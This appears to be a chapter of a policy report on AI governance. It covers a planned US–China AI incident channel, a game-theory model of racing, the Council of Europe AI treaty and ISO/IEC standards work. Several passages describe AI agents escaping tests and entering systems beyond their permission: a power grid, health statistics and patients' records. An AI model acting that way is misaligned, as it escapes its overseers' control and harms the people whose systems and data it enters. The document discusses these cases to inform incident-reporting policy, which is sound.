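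At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Their statements, reproduced side by side in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one refers to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, and promises the next exchange "by" November rather than "in" November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

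The channel was still largely a plan. A week later, Brown (2026) still described it in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* as something the United States would propose. On 10 November Bessent said that the countries "are establishing" it so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. Bessent also wanted the dialogue to cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. China's public summary did not mention those topics.

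EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* pointed out that neither government has said who will staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after a warning. These omissions could matter within hours. Suppose an agent escapes from a test at an American laboratory on a Saturday night and enters the network of a power company in Guangdong. The laboratory has to notice and tell Washington. An official there has to decide whether the intrusion is serious enough to report when nobody has lost power yet. Someone in Beijing has to take the call and decide whether to believe the intrusion was an accident, since an American intelligence service would say the same about a deliberate attack.

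Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set criteria for notice in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar agreement on AI might list intrusions into power grids, hospitals and military networks as incidents to report, and set a deadline in hours.

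Even with a clear threshold, each government would have reasons to stay quiet. Warning a rival that a model has escaped would tell it what the model can do and where the developer's security failed. Disclosure was slow even in Australia, a US ally, where OpenAI's agent got into the country's health statistics in June, three months before the prime minister disclosed it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. That seems wise, but it would do little to help the power company in Guangdong.

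By 17 November neither government had announced a date for that month's exchange, and it is still unconfirmed whether it took place. The dialogue also began under the trade consultations, and the September summit extended the trade truce by only two months. If the truce collapsed, the dialogue might end too, just when mistrust made it most useful.

### Why both may keep racing

Game theorists use a simple model, the prisoner's dilemma, to explain how two rivals can reach a result that both dislike. Suppose the United States and China each choose either to restrain frontier AI development or to race. The table gives an invented score for each outcome, with the American score first.

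| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China shows restraint, the United States scores 3 for restraint and 4 for racing. If China races, the United States scores 0 for restraint and 1 for racing. Racing is better for the United States in both cases, and China faces the same payoffs. So both race and score 1, although each would score 3 if both showed restraint. A promise of restraint doesn't help, because each side would still gain by breaking it.

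Verification reduces the expected gain from cheating. Let *p* be the probability that inspectors catch a cheat early enough for the other side to start racing too, which leaves both with 1. Racing against a restrained rival then yields 4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p* on average. This is less than the 3 from mutual restraint when *p* is greater than 1/3, so inspectors could make restraint worthwhile even if they missed more than half of all violations.

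But each side must also believe that the other intends to show restraint. If the United States shows restraint while China races, it scores only *p* on average, because it joins the race only when inspectors catch China. If China shows restraint with probability *q*, American restraint scores an average of 3*q* + *p*(1 − *q*) and racing scores (4 − 3*p*)*q* + (1 − *q*). Restraint is better when *q* is greater than (1 − *p*)/(2*p*). If inspectors catch half of all violations, the United States would need to think Chinese restraint more likely than not. If they catch 90%, a 6% chance would be enough, so good verification can replace most of the trust that the two governments lack.

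Repeated dealings work in a similar way. Suppose the two sides choose again every year, and each restrains itself until the other races, then races every year after that. If a point next year is worth a fraction *d* of a point today, permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Racing now is worth 4 this year and 1 in every later year, or 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good when *d* is 1/3 or more. Each side has to find out what the other did last year, so some form of verification is still needed.

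The result is sensitive to the size of the prize. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, inspectors would have to catch more than 7/9 (about 78%) of violations, and *d* would have to be at least 7/9. A government that expects the first superintelligence to settle the contest permanently would value the prize even more. It might also doubt that the loser could retaliate the next year.

### Where the model misleads

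The table assumes that both governments prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Trump's comments suggest that he does not, at least while the United States leads. If the American score for a mutual race were 3.5 instead of 1, the United States would race even if inspectors caught every violation. Before better verification could help, someone would have to convince the American government that the race is more dangerous, or its lead less secure, than it thinks.

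Evidence of danger could change each side's choice more than inspectors do. If racing while the other side held back brought a serious risk of losing control of the model, its value might fall from 4 to 2. Each side would then prefer to restrain as long as it expected the other to, even without inspections, although fear of the other could still start a race. A channel that only passes on honest accounts of accidents might therefore do more for restraint than its modest design implies. It could also have the opposite effect if one government took the other's accidents as a sign of how far ahead the other was.

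Governments also do not train most of the models themselves. Several developers in the United States are racing each other, so a president who wanted national restraint would have to bind all of them. A company can sometimes hold back alone, as OpenAI did on 28 September when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. But the accord its competitors signed the next day did not require them to wait. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race between developers.

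Real governments can also trade across issues, which is not represented in the table. Suppose the United States offered to sell China advanced chips as long as China showed restraint, and China valued the chips at 2 points. China would then score 5 for restraint if the United States also showed restraint and 2 if it did not, compared with 4 and 1 for racing. Restraint would be China's better choice whatever the United States did. Bessent kept export controls out of the September talks, so this bargain is not on offer. Washington has reason to be cautious, since China could keep the chips and use them to race later.

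## The Council of Europe's treaty on AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The treaty would oblige its parties to control how AI affects people within their own countries, whereas the United States and China have agreed with each other on little more than a warning channel. Eleven states from outside the Council helped to negotiate the convention, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. WAICO's founding agreement is also a treaty, but it mainly sets up an organisation, so the Framework Convention is the better test of what states will accept when rules on AI are binding.

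### What a party must do

The treaty requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures that keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to retirement (Council of Europe, 2024). A state whose laws already do this need not pass new ones. *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Rotenberg, 2025) reprints the official explanatory report, which adds that the treaty creates no new human rights and that non-binding guidance can count as a measure.

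The duties vary a good deal in strength:

| Subject | Duty | Room left to the party |
|---|---|---|
| Equality (Article 10) | Ensure that AI activities respect equality and the ban on discrimination | Existing law may be enough |
| Notice (Article 15) | Seek to ensure that people know when they are interacting with AI | Only "as appropriate for the context" |
| Testing (Article 16) | Require tests before first use and after major changes | Only "where appropriate" |
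| Bans (Article 16) | Assess whether some uses need a ban or moratorium | The party may decide that none do |
| Oversight (Article 26) | Have an independent body with the necessary powers, expertise and resources | The party chooses the body |

The duty on oversight is probably the most useful, because a government cannot meet it with a statement of principles.

### A stopped benefit in Sarajevo

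Suppose the treaty is in force and a welfare office in Sarajevo buys software that scores benefit claims for fraud risk. The software was trained on past investigations, which concentrated on districts with many Roma residents, so it gives people from those districts higher scores. An official relies on one of these scores and stops a mother's payments.

The treaty covers the office because it is a public authority, and the software company when it acts on the office's behalf. Bosnia and Herzegovina would need rules for assessing the software's risks and monitoring its effects. Where appropriate, these would include testing it before use and considering the views of the people affected. Comparing how often the software wrongly flagged people in each district would probably have exposed the bias.

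The mother may not know that software was involved. The duty of notice covers people who interact with an AI system, such as a chatbot, and she only received a letter. Article 14 is more helpful because it requires measures to ensure that systems that could significantly affect human rights are documented, and that affected people get the relevant information "where appropriate and applicable". The information must be enough for her to contest a decision that the software made or "substantially informed", and she must be able to complain to a competent authority.

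She would still see only her own case, and could not detect a pattern across districts from one letter. In September 2026 the Council announced a tool, which it had helped to fund, for detecting such discrimination and finding redress (Council of Europe's *How can we detect AI systems contributing to discrimination?* (2026)).

If the authority agreed with her, Bosnian law would determine whether she got her money back and whether the office had to switch off the software. The treaty calls for "accessible and effective remedies" but does not set an amount of compensation or a deadline. If the Bosnian courts rejected her case, she could apply to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against all 46 Council members. That court would apply the older European Convention on Human Rights rather than the AI treaty, and a claimant in Canada or Japan could not bring a case there.

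### Two ways to cover companies

If a private bank used the same software to refuse loans, its customers' protection would depend on a declaration that Article 3 requires from each party to the treaty. Each party must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks those companies create.

The Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl reproduces three of these declarations on its page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway and the EU chose to apply the full obligations, the EU through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures.

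According to the explanatory report, other measures need not include legislation and can be voluntary. A government could therefore try to meet a binding duty by persuading its companies to sign a pledge, perhaps one like the White House accord of September 2026. It would still have to respect its existing human rights obligations, and the other parties would see which option it had chosen. The drafters expected governments that chose the weaker option to change their approach as their regulation of companies evolved, but the treaty sets no date for this.

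### Security, defence and unreleased models

The treaty does not cover national defence, which the Council's founding statute also excludes. The exemption for national security was more of a political choice. Parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, as well as the civilian uses of a system that also has a security use.

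The exemption for research matters more for frontier models. The treaty does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer could therefore train a model of any size without coming under the treaty. If an agent escaped from a test and read patients' records, the treaty would arguably apply to the test, because privacy is a human right. According to the explanatory report, a system should also comply in principle once it is available for use, including in how its developer designed it.

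The treaty does not require a licence or set a compute threshold. Under Article 25, governments should exchange information about significant risks, including those found in research and in private companies, but only "as appropriate". This could support the kind of incident reporting requested in the September call and by the company executives, but the article does not specify which incidents to report or how quickly.

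### Reports to other governments

Parties follow up on the treaty through a Conference of the Parties, made up of their representatives. Each party must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the treaty and help governments settle disputes amicably. The Council's Secretary General convenes it when necessary, or when the Council's Committee of Ministers or a majority of the parties asks.

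The treaty creates no inspectorate, provides for no fines, and gives nobody the right to enter a ministry or a data centre. The Conference cannot penalise a government for ignoring its recommendations. A party that no longer wants to comply can leave after a little over three months.

The independent body in each country therefore has to do the checking. Unlike in Trager and colleagues' certification scheme, no outside auditors would examine that body, so other governments would mostly have to judge it from its own government's report.

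### Two ratifications out of five

The treaty is not yet in force. Five signatories must ratify it, including at least three Council members. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed.

The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026). The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) shows that Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified it on 28 October. The treaty needs three more ratifications, and at least two must come from Council of Europe member states because the EU is not a member. As of 26 November, the Council had recorded no ratifications that month. Even if all three came in December, the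 treaty could not take effect before 1 April 2027.

The treaty has 21 signatories: the EU, 15 Council members outside the EU, and five states outside the Council (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). Rotenberg gave the number as 37 in January 2025, counting each of the EU's 27 members separately.

Some of the delay comes from governments preparing new laws. Switzerland signed in March 2025, and the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* set a deadline of the end of 2026 for sending a bill out for consultation. The date is now spring 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *artificial intelligence*. The bill will contain rules on transparency, data protection, discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The treaty is slow, but it is evidently more than a declaration, because it led Switzerland to write this bill.

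The United States signed on the first day, when Joe Biden was president. The State Department said the treaty set a baseline in international law for government AI activities that respect rights. In October 2026, Overheid.nl still listed the American signature, but no ratification. Ratification looks very unlikely under an administration that rejects global governance of AI. The United States could end even the limited duty that comes with a signature by announcing that it does not intend to join, as it did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

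### The price of American participation

The first public draft, from early 2023, covered AI activities by both public authorities and private companies. The Council's negotiating committee then revised it. The Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) combined the chair's proposals with provisions that negotiators had provisionally agreed. In December, when the Council of Europe (2023) published the text for the final round of talks, the negotiators were still choosing among several versions of the clause on companies. They eventually agreed on the choice in Article 3.

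The news site Euractiv reported during the talks that the United States, with support from Britain, Canada and others, wanted the treaty to cover only public authorities unless a state chose to include companies. The European Commission resisted. Both positions were reasonable, because a treaty without the United States would miss most of the leading developers, but a treaty that let it exempt those developers would achieve little more. The compromise at least gave every party some duty to deal with risks from companies.

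Critics objected to the treaty even before governments adopted it. In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, called the draft a missed opportunity. It warned that the provisions were so general and largely declarative that countries would apply them differently. In an open letter, civil society groups had urged negotiators to cover companies and public authorities equally and to reject a blanket exemption for national security. When the treaty opened for signature, Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who had helped draft it, said its principles were so broad and had so many caveats that they might be hard to enforce.

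The critics seem to be right about companies, since voluntary measures can satisfy the duty. They are less convincing if they expect the treaty's general wording to make it useless to the mother in Sarajevo. A Bosnian lawyer could cite Article 14 to argue that the office must explain its decision, even though the article leaves the details to national law.

The concessions that weakened the treaty have so far done little to widen participation. Of the eleven states from outside the Council of Europe that took part in the negotiations, five have signed and none has ratified. Australia, Argentina, Mexico, Peru, Costa Rica and the Holy See have not signed. The EU, which wanted stronger rules for companies, ratified first. The United States, the most important government to bring in, has not ratified, although it could probably do so without passing many new laws for its developers. A stricter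 text might have attracted even fewer governments.

China did not take part in the negotiations, so it can join only if invited. Once the treaty is in force, the Committee of Ministers may invite other states, but only if every party to the treaty agrees. This rule helps protect the treaty's commitment to democracy, but makes it harder to extend the treaty to China, the second-largest producer of frontier models.

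### Tightening a treaty later

Defenders of a broad framework usually argue that governments can join first and strengthen the rules later. The treaty's preamble allows for this by providing for "further instruments" on specific issues, although an earlier Council of Europe draft had mentioned "further binding or non-binding instruments" for specific sectors. Two older Council treaties suggest how well this might work.

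The data protection convention, Convention 108, opened for signature in 1981 and took effect in 1985. Rotenberg counts 55 ratifications, nine of them from outside the Council. The convention became stricter only slowly. The Council didn't add a protocol requiring independent supervisory authorities until 2001, and it bound only the parties that ratified it. A broader update followed in 2018, but by mid-2025 it still lacked the 38 ratifications it needed to take effect. The AI treaty has the advantage of requiring independent oversight from the start.

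The Convention on Cybercrime, opened in 2001, has spread further. It had 76 parties, including the United States, when Rotenberg wrote, and the Council of Europe recorded the accessions of Seychelles in September 2026 and Kazakhstan in October. But it is a poor precedent for starting with weak rules, because from the beginning it required parties to make hacking a crime and to help one another's police obtain electronic evidence. That help gave governments a practical reason to join, and the AI treaty offers nothing comparable.

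Later additions to the cybercrime convention have also moved slowly. A protocol on faster access to electronic evidence opened for signature in May 2022. Norway signed it in July 2025, according to the Council of Europe, and Hungary ratified it in February 2026.

Amending the AI treaty would be harder still, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. Each new party therefore gains a veto over stricter rules. A separate protocol would avoid the veto, but governments that disliked it could stay with the original text. Any party can also act alone by changing its declaration to apply the full obligations to companies.

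A twenty-year delay might be tolerable for rules on benefit decisions, since courts and national legislatures can fill some of the gaps. It would be far too long for frontier models, which can change substantially within months. Some governments may look elsewhere for the missing detail. The Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) reports that participants at a February meeting discussed industry pledges, codes of ethics and standards as ways to implement the treaty. Standards bodies can revise a standard without asking any parliament to ratify it.

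## How ISO and IEC write an AI standard

Dozens of national standards bodies have to agree on the text of an AI standard, which often takes three years or more, but no parliament has to approve it. Most of this work happens in SC 42, the AI subcommittee that ISO and IEC created in 2017 under JTC 1, their joint committee on information technology. At its first meeting, SC 42 added societal concerns to its programme in response to comments from ISO's technical management board.

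The committee has grown quickly. In December 2020, ISO counted six published standards and 22 under development. By September 2025, SC 42 had 40 published documents and 61 active projects, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), up from 44 projects in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024). It had published eight documents in the previous year and started 17. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of participating members, the national bodies that commit to voting and contributing, rose from 31 to 49. Another 26 were observers, which can comment and attend meetings but do not vote on the committee's internal decisions.

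Americans hold both top posts in SC 42. ANSI runs the secretariat, which circulates drafts, compiles comments and keeps projects on schedule, and Wael William Diab has chaired the committee since it began. Both must set aside their national positions under the ISO/IEC Directives, the rules for this work, which ISO/IEC (2026) reissued in July. The chair has no vote but decides when the members have reached consensus, which can matter more. ISO lists Diab's term as running until the end of 2027. Somebody else should then take over, because the Directives limit anyone to nine years in total as chair of a committee. ANSI will nominate the successor, and two-thirds of JTC 1's participating members that vote will have to approve the choice.

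### Vocabulary, methods and few limits

Five working groups write most of the standards. The table gives examples, with the home country of each group's convener (its leader) in November 2024, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1.

| Working group | Convener from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational standards | Canada | Terminology (ISO/IEC 22989), impact assessment (42005) |
| Data | United States | Data quality for machine learning (5259 series) |
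| Trustworthiness | Ireland | Risk management (23894), controllability (8200), explainability (6254) |
| Use cases and applications | Japan | Life cycle of an AI system (5338), a collection of over 185 use cases (24030) |
| Computational approaches | China | Knowledge engineering (5392), computing devices for machine learning (17903) |

The foundational group also wrote ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard that companies can be certified against. Six groups run jointly with other committees cover software testing, health care, functional safety, language processing, conformity assessment and finance.

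Most of these documents define terms, describe good practice or explain how to measure something. Few tell a developer what result a system must achieve. In 2022, for example, SC 42 published a method for assessing classifiers, programs that sort things into categories such as spam and ordinary email. Two suppliers that follow the method can compare their error rates fairly, but the buyer still has to decide how many errors are acceptable.

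A newer project on reporting AI incidents could supply categories for the planned warning channel between the United States and China, so that the two governments would not have to invent them during a crisis. The project could not oblige developers to report anything.

### From proposal to publication

The current Directives replaced separate rules for ISO, IEC and JTC 1 and took effect on 5 October 2026. They divide the work into these stages:

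| Stage | Who decides whether it goes ahead | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens the vote |
| Working draft | The working group, by consensus | No fixed period |
| Committee draft | The chair, who judges whether members agree | 8 to 16 weeks for comments on each draft |
| Enquiry draft | All national bodies, in a vote with two tests | 12 weeks |
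| Final draft | All national bodies, with the same two tests | 6 weeks |
| Publication | Nobody votes | Within 6 weeks |

ISO/IEC 22989, on AI concepts and terminology, went through this process under the earlier rules. It gives companies, regulators and other committees a shared vocabulary. Anyone can download it for free, as Diab (2024) told Europe's telecommunications standards body in *Overview of the AI Standards Program and Novel Ecosystem Approach*.

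A proposal can come from a national body, another committee or certain outside organisations. The proposer nominates a project leader and should supply a first draft, or at least an outline. Supplying this text is a considerable advantage, because the other members then spend much of their time amending it. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of the members voting in favour must also nominate experts to do the work. A national body that votes against must give its reasons, or its vote does not count.

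The experts then write a working draft. They act in a personal capacity, so an expert from Germany can support wording that Germany's national body later votes against. A project editor turns the group's decisions into text. For a vocabulary such as ISO/IEC 22989, whose project editor was Wei Wei, from Germany, this means settling on one definition when several fields already use the same word differently.

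National bodies send their main comments on the committee draft. The committee must respond to every comment, and the chair can keep circulating revised drafts until the participating members agree. The chair may skip this stage if the experts already agree and skipping it would not endanger consensus or quality.

The enquiry draft goes to every national body in ISO and IEC, including those that take no part in SC 42. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it can go straight to publication. Otherwise the national bodies vote again on a final draft, and after that the committee may correct only obvious editorial errors. ISO and IEC issued the enquiry draft on terminology in June 2021 (ISO/IEC, 2021) and published the finished standard 13 months later, on 19 July 2022 (ISO/IEC, 2022).

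Voting and comment periods alone add up to 38 weeks if each stage happens once and runs its usual length. Drafting takes much longer. SC 42 agreed to put its taxonomy of AI transparency to a proposal vote in October 2021, and the enquiry vote on the draft (ISO/IEC, 2024) closed 33 months later, on 17 July 2024. The explainability standard was published at least four years after the decision to hold its proposal vote.

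Such delays are now riskier. Rossi (2026), in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, warned ISO's members that a project must reach the approval stage within 36 months. International standards can get one extension of up to a year, and ISO or IEC automatically cancels projects that miss the deadline. The explainability standard would probably have missed the 36-month deadline. The rule should clear out stalled projects, but it may also give members that dislike a draft a reason to prolong the argument.

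By February 2024, SC 42 was working on an amendment to its finished vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, to cover generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The enquiry vote on the amendment, ISO/IEC (2025), did not close until 18 November 2025.

### A majority that is not enough

A draft has to pass two tests at the enquiry stage. At least two-thirds of the votes from participating members must be in favour, and no more than one-quarter of all votes may be against. Suppose that 30 participating members and eight other national bodies vote on a draft about testing chatbots:

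| | For | Against | Share against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members | 23 | 7 | 23% |
| Other national bodies | 3 | 5 | 63% |
| All voters | 26 | 12 | 32% |

The draft passes the first test, with 77% of the participating members in favour. It would also have passed the second if only those members had voted, but the other national bodies' votes raise the negative share to 32%, so the draft fails.

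Outside votes can also help a draft pass. If the participating members had split 22 to 8, the 27% against would have been just over the limit, but eight outside votes in favour would have brought it down to 21%. Outside votes don't count towards the two-thirds test, however. If participating members voted 19 to 11 in favour, 20 outside votes in favour would reduce the negative share to 22%, but the draft would still fail because only 63% of participating members supported it.

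Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. If four of the five outside opponents in the table had voted against the draft without technical comments, the tally would have been 8 against out of 34, or 24%, and the draft would have passed. A government that opposes a standard for political reasons therefore needs engineers to supply technical objections for a negative vote to count.

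After a failed vote, the committee can revise the draft and try again, return to an earlier stage, or cancel the project. It can also turn the draft into a technical specification, a document for subjects that are still developing. A technical specification can also contain requirements, but it needs approval from only two-thirds of the participating members that vote. The chatbot draft, with 23 of 30 in favour, could pass in that form regardless of the other national bodies' views. Those bodies would have stopped it from becoming an international standard, but companies could start using much the same text.

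### What counts as consensus

A vote is meant to confirm an agreement that the members have already reached. The Directives define consensus as "general agreement", which need not be unanimous but requires that no major group with a stake in the standard keeps opposing a point of substance. The committee must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

The committee's leaders decide case by case which groups count as major, and much depends on that decision. They must hear sustained opposition and try in good faith to resolve it. If they fail, they can record the objection and carry on, and the objector can appeal. When it is doubtful whether members agree on a revised committee draft, approval by two-thirds of the participating members that vote can be enough to move it forward.

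These rules probably make it easier to agree on a definition or a procedure than on a numerical limit. Suppose a working group wants to require that software for reading chest scans miss no more than 2% of tumours. A company whose product misses 3% would have to improve it or lose customers, so its experts would have good reason to object. They might also argue, perhaps correctly, that the test scans do not resemble those in real hospitals. The group may then replace the limit with a requirement that each company measure its error rate in a specified way and report the result. The objecting company could comply without changing its product, so it may well drop its opposition.

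Consensus cannot be the whole explanation, because companies and countries also have to agree on the IEC's standards for electrical appliances, and those contain numerical limits. Engineers can measure the current leaking from a refrigerator, but they have no comparable test for many AI risks. SC 42 also writes mostly for all industries, and an error rate that would be harmless in a film recommendation system could be fatal in a hospital. Specialised committees, such as the one for medical equipment, may be better placed to set limits for particular products.

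Definitions can have consequences too. If a standard's definition of AI left out simple statistical scoring, a bank's use of such scoring for loans would fall outside any later standard or law that adopted the definition. But publishing a definition does not immediately cause any product to fail a test, and the people the bank refuses loans are unlikely to be following the committee's work.

### Who can afford to take part

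Companies cannot join ISO or IEC, but their employees can join a national committee, and the national body can then nominate them as experts. Academics, officials and campaigners can become experts the same way. SC 42 has more than 800 experts. Its membership figures cover countries and people, not employers, so they don't show how far companies dominate the work.

The workload gives companies an advantage. If following one group properly took 20 days a year, following all five working groups and the six joint groups would take 220 days, about a full working year for one person. A large developer can treat that as a business expense because the standard may affect what it sells. A university would have to take a researcher away from work that brings in grants and publications, and a consumer group might have to give up a campaign.

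National bodies face a similar burden. A standard usually needs up to three votes over about three years, so 61 projects could produce some 60 votes a year, or more than one a week. A participating member that misses a vote gets a reminder, and becomes an observer if it does not respond satisfactorily within four weeks. Abstaining counts as taking part, so a small national body can keep its place by abstaining on everything it has no time to read, but then it has no effect on the results of those votes.

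Developing countries make up more than a third of SC 42's national bodies, a larger share than they have of frontier developers. The share was already 33% in October 2023, when Diab (2024), in *SC 42 Summary of Plenary Outcomes*, counted 60 national bodies, so poorer countries have joined at about the same rate as richer ones. They are much less represented among the people who run the groups. Of the 13 conveners listed in November 2024, including those from partner committees, 11 came from rich countries and the other two came from China and South Africa. The parent committee has a similar gap. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed 25 participating members for its May 2026 meeting in São Paulo, of which only Nigeria and South Africa were African.

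Outside organisations can take part as liaisons. Those in the highest category may propose standards and appoint experts, but they do not vote. SC 42 had eight such liaisons in 2020, and ISO's current page lists 26. They include the OECD, UNESCO, the European Commission and several industry associations in fields such as medical technology, robotics and cloud security. Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation are the only consumer and labour organisations among them. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, whose lawyer criticised the Council of Europe's treaty, can take part only in working groups.

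A trade union could propose a standard on AI that monitors warehouse workers, and its experts could help write it. National bodies would still have to approve the project, supply other experts and vote for the final text. If employers had more influence than unions in most national committees, that text might differ considerably from the union's proposal.

### One vote for each country

Defenders of the system reply that nobody can buy a second vote, since a country with hundreds of AI companies has the same vote as a country with none. If all 75 members and observers of SC 42 voted on a draft and nobody else did, it would take 19 negative votes to stop it, or 17 if all of those came from participating members. Committees must respond to every comment, and anyone who thinks a committee has ignored an objection can ask their national body to appeal.

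This protects well against domination by one country, but less well against domination by an industry. A company with offices in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and India could have employees on five national committees, all making the same case. Under the Directives, each national body is to take account of all relevant interests in its country, but it decides how. Whether companies capture a standard may therefore depend more on who attends national committee meetings than on the international vote.

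The duty to respond to comments helps people who have the time and expertise to make them. Drafts go to the national bodies, and access for everyone else depends on local arrangements. Germany's national body offered the ISO/IEC enquiry draft on terminology for sale from €76.70, although the finished standard is free. A company could easily pay that, but the cost would add up for a volunteer trying to follow dozens of drafts.

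The United States and China have both tried to gain influence in the standards bodies, the United States through its AI Action Plan. China hosted SC 42's first meeting and leads its working group on computation. It could use the new organisation in Shanghai to gather support for Chinese proposals.

It is harder to show that the United States or China controls the results. When SC 42 reappointed the editors of 11 documents in October 2020, experts from Britain were editing four of them, and experts from Germany and France two each. China, India and Japan had one each, and the United States had none, although it held the chair and the secretariat. Editors must follow their group's instructions, so these numbers are only a rough guide to influence. Still, they suggest that European experts had a larger part in the early drafting than a rivalry between the United States and China would imply.

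Blocs could matter more than single countries. The national bodies of the 29 states that signed the Shanghai agreement could probably block a draft if they all took part and voted together, and so could those of the EU's 27 members. Neither group could pass a draft alone, because approval normally takes at least three-quarters of all the votes. An influential country therefore has a better chance of stopping a standard than of imposing one on others.

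### Cheaper to attend, still costly to write

SC 42 has made its work easier to follow. It runs free online workshops twice a year, which have led to several new projects. Each workshop had about 800 registrations in 2024. People can also attend its main meetings remotely. About a third of the roughly 250 delegates did so in October 2023, and by 2025 about half did. Remote attendance saves poorer countries the cost of flights and hotels, but someone still has to pay for the expert's time.

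The new Directives encourage secretariats to look for chairs in other countries, and they let committees appoint vice-chairs. Either change could bring more people from developing countries into leading positions, but neither requires it. ISO also has a "twinning" policy, which pairs an experienced national body with one that wants to build its skills. Rossi explains that this policy continues but has moved from the Directives into separate guidance.

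ISO has been more systematic about gender. It promises "All voices heard" in its strategy, under which it aims for a better balance of women and men on its committees. Every enquiry draft must now come with a declaration on how its authors considered gender. But ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) reported that the subcommittee on information security was still the only ISO committee with its own gender action plan.

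None of these measures pays experts from poorer countries for the weeks they spend on drafting. The trust fund that Finlay and Bogantes Zamora proposed for the UN's AI talks would be more useful if it also covered standards work. If a working group on testing has no members who speak African languages or Caribbean creoles, it could easily approve a method that works well in English without checking whether it works in Haitian Creole.

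## ISO/IEC 42001 and what its certificate shows

Since December 2023, companies have been able to get their management of AI certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an SC 42 standard. It is a management system standard, so it sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work but no level of performance for a model. SC 42 also publishes advice on managing risk (ISO/IEC 23894) and assessing impacts (ISO/IEC 42005), but *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that these are guidance, which a company cannot get certified against. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted ISO/IEC 42001 word for word. Europe's standards bodies did the same in March 2026, which obliged national bodies in 34 countries to adopt it by September, although companies in those countries don't have to use it.

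### What an organisation has to do

An organisation first chooses which activities its management system will cover. The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), allows this scope to be a single part of a larger company. The organisation then identifies who has an interest in its AI, such as customers and regulators, and decides which of their requirements it will address. Its top managers adopt an AI policy, which must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, and make someone responsible for the management system.

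The organisation next assesses risks. It writes its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and judges its AI systems by them. ISO/IEC 23894 gives advice on this. According to a comparison by NIST, the US standards agency, the advice covers matters such as who is accountable, what resources they need and how to consult other people.

A separate impact assessment deals with effects on individuals, groups and society. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) gives guidance on it, covering where and in which languages a system will operate, the people it directly affects, and misuse the organisation could reasonably foresee. Separating the two assessments is useful because a company can reduce its own risk without helping anyone else. The Cloud Security Alliance describes how StackAware, a certified consultancy,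 relied on an indemnity from OpenAI to pass on some of the risk of copyright lawsuits. That was sensible, but a company that insured itself against discrimination claims in the same way would do nothing for the people its model rejected.

The organisation then chooses controls, or measures that reduce or otherwise change a risk. Annex A lists 38 of them under nine objectives, as Mohandas explains in a guide to the annex. They range from policies and staff roles to data quality, testing, event logs and relations with suppliers. An organisation can omit controls or add its own, but it must record its choices in a "statement of applicability" and justify each omission. Afterwards it monitors the results, audits itself, reports to its top managers and corrects any problems.

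### A company that scores job applicants

Suppose a company in Leeds called Brightwell sells a model that reads CVs and scores applicants from 0 to 100. Employers interview the people with the highest scores. Brightwell's main documents might look like this:

| Document | What Brightwell writes in it |
|---|---|
| Scope statement | Development, sale and support of the scoring model |
| AI policy | Brightwell will follow employment law and keep improving its management of AI |
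| Risk criteria | Women must reach the shortlist at 80% or more of the rate for men |
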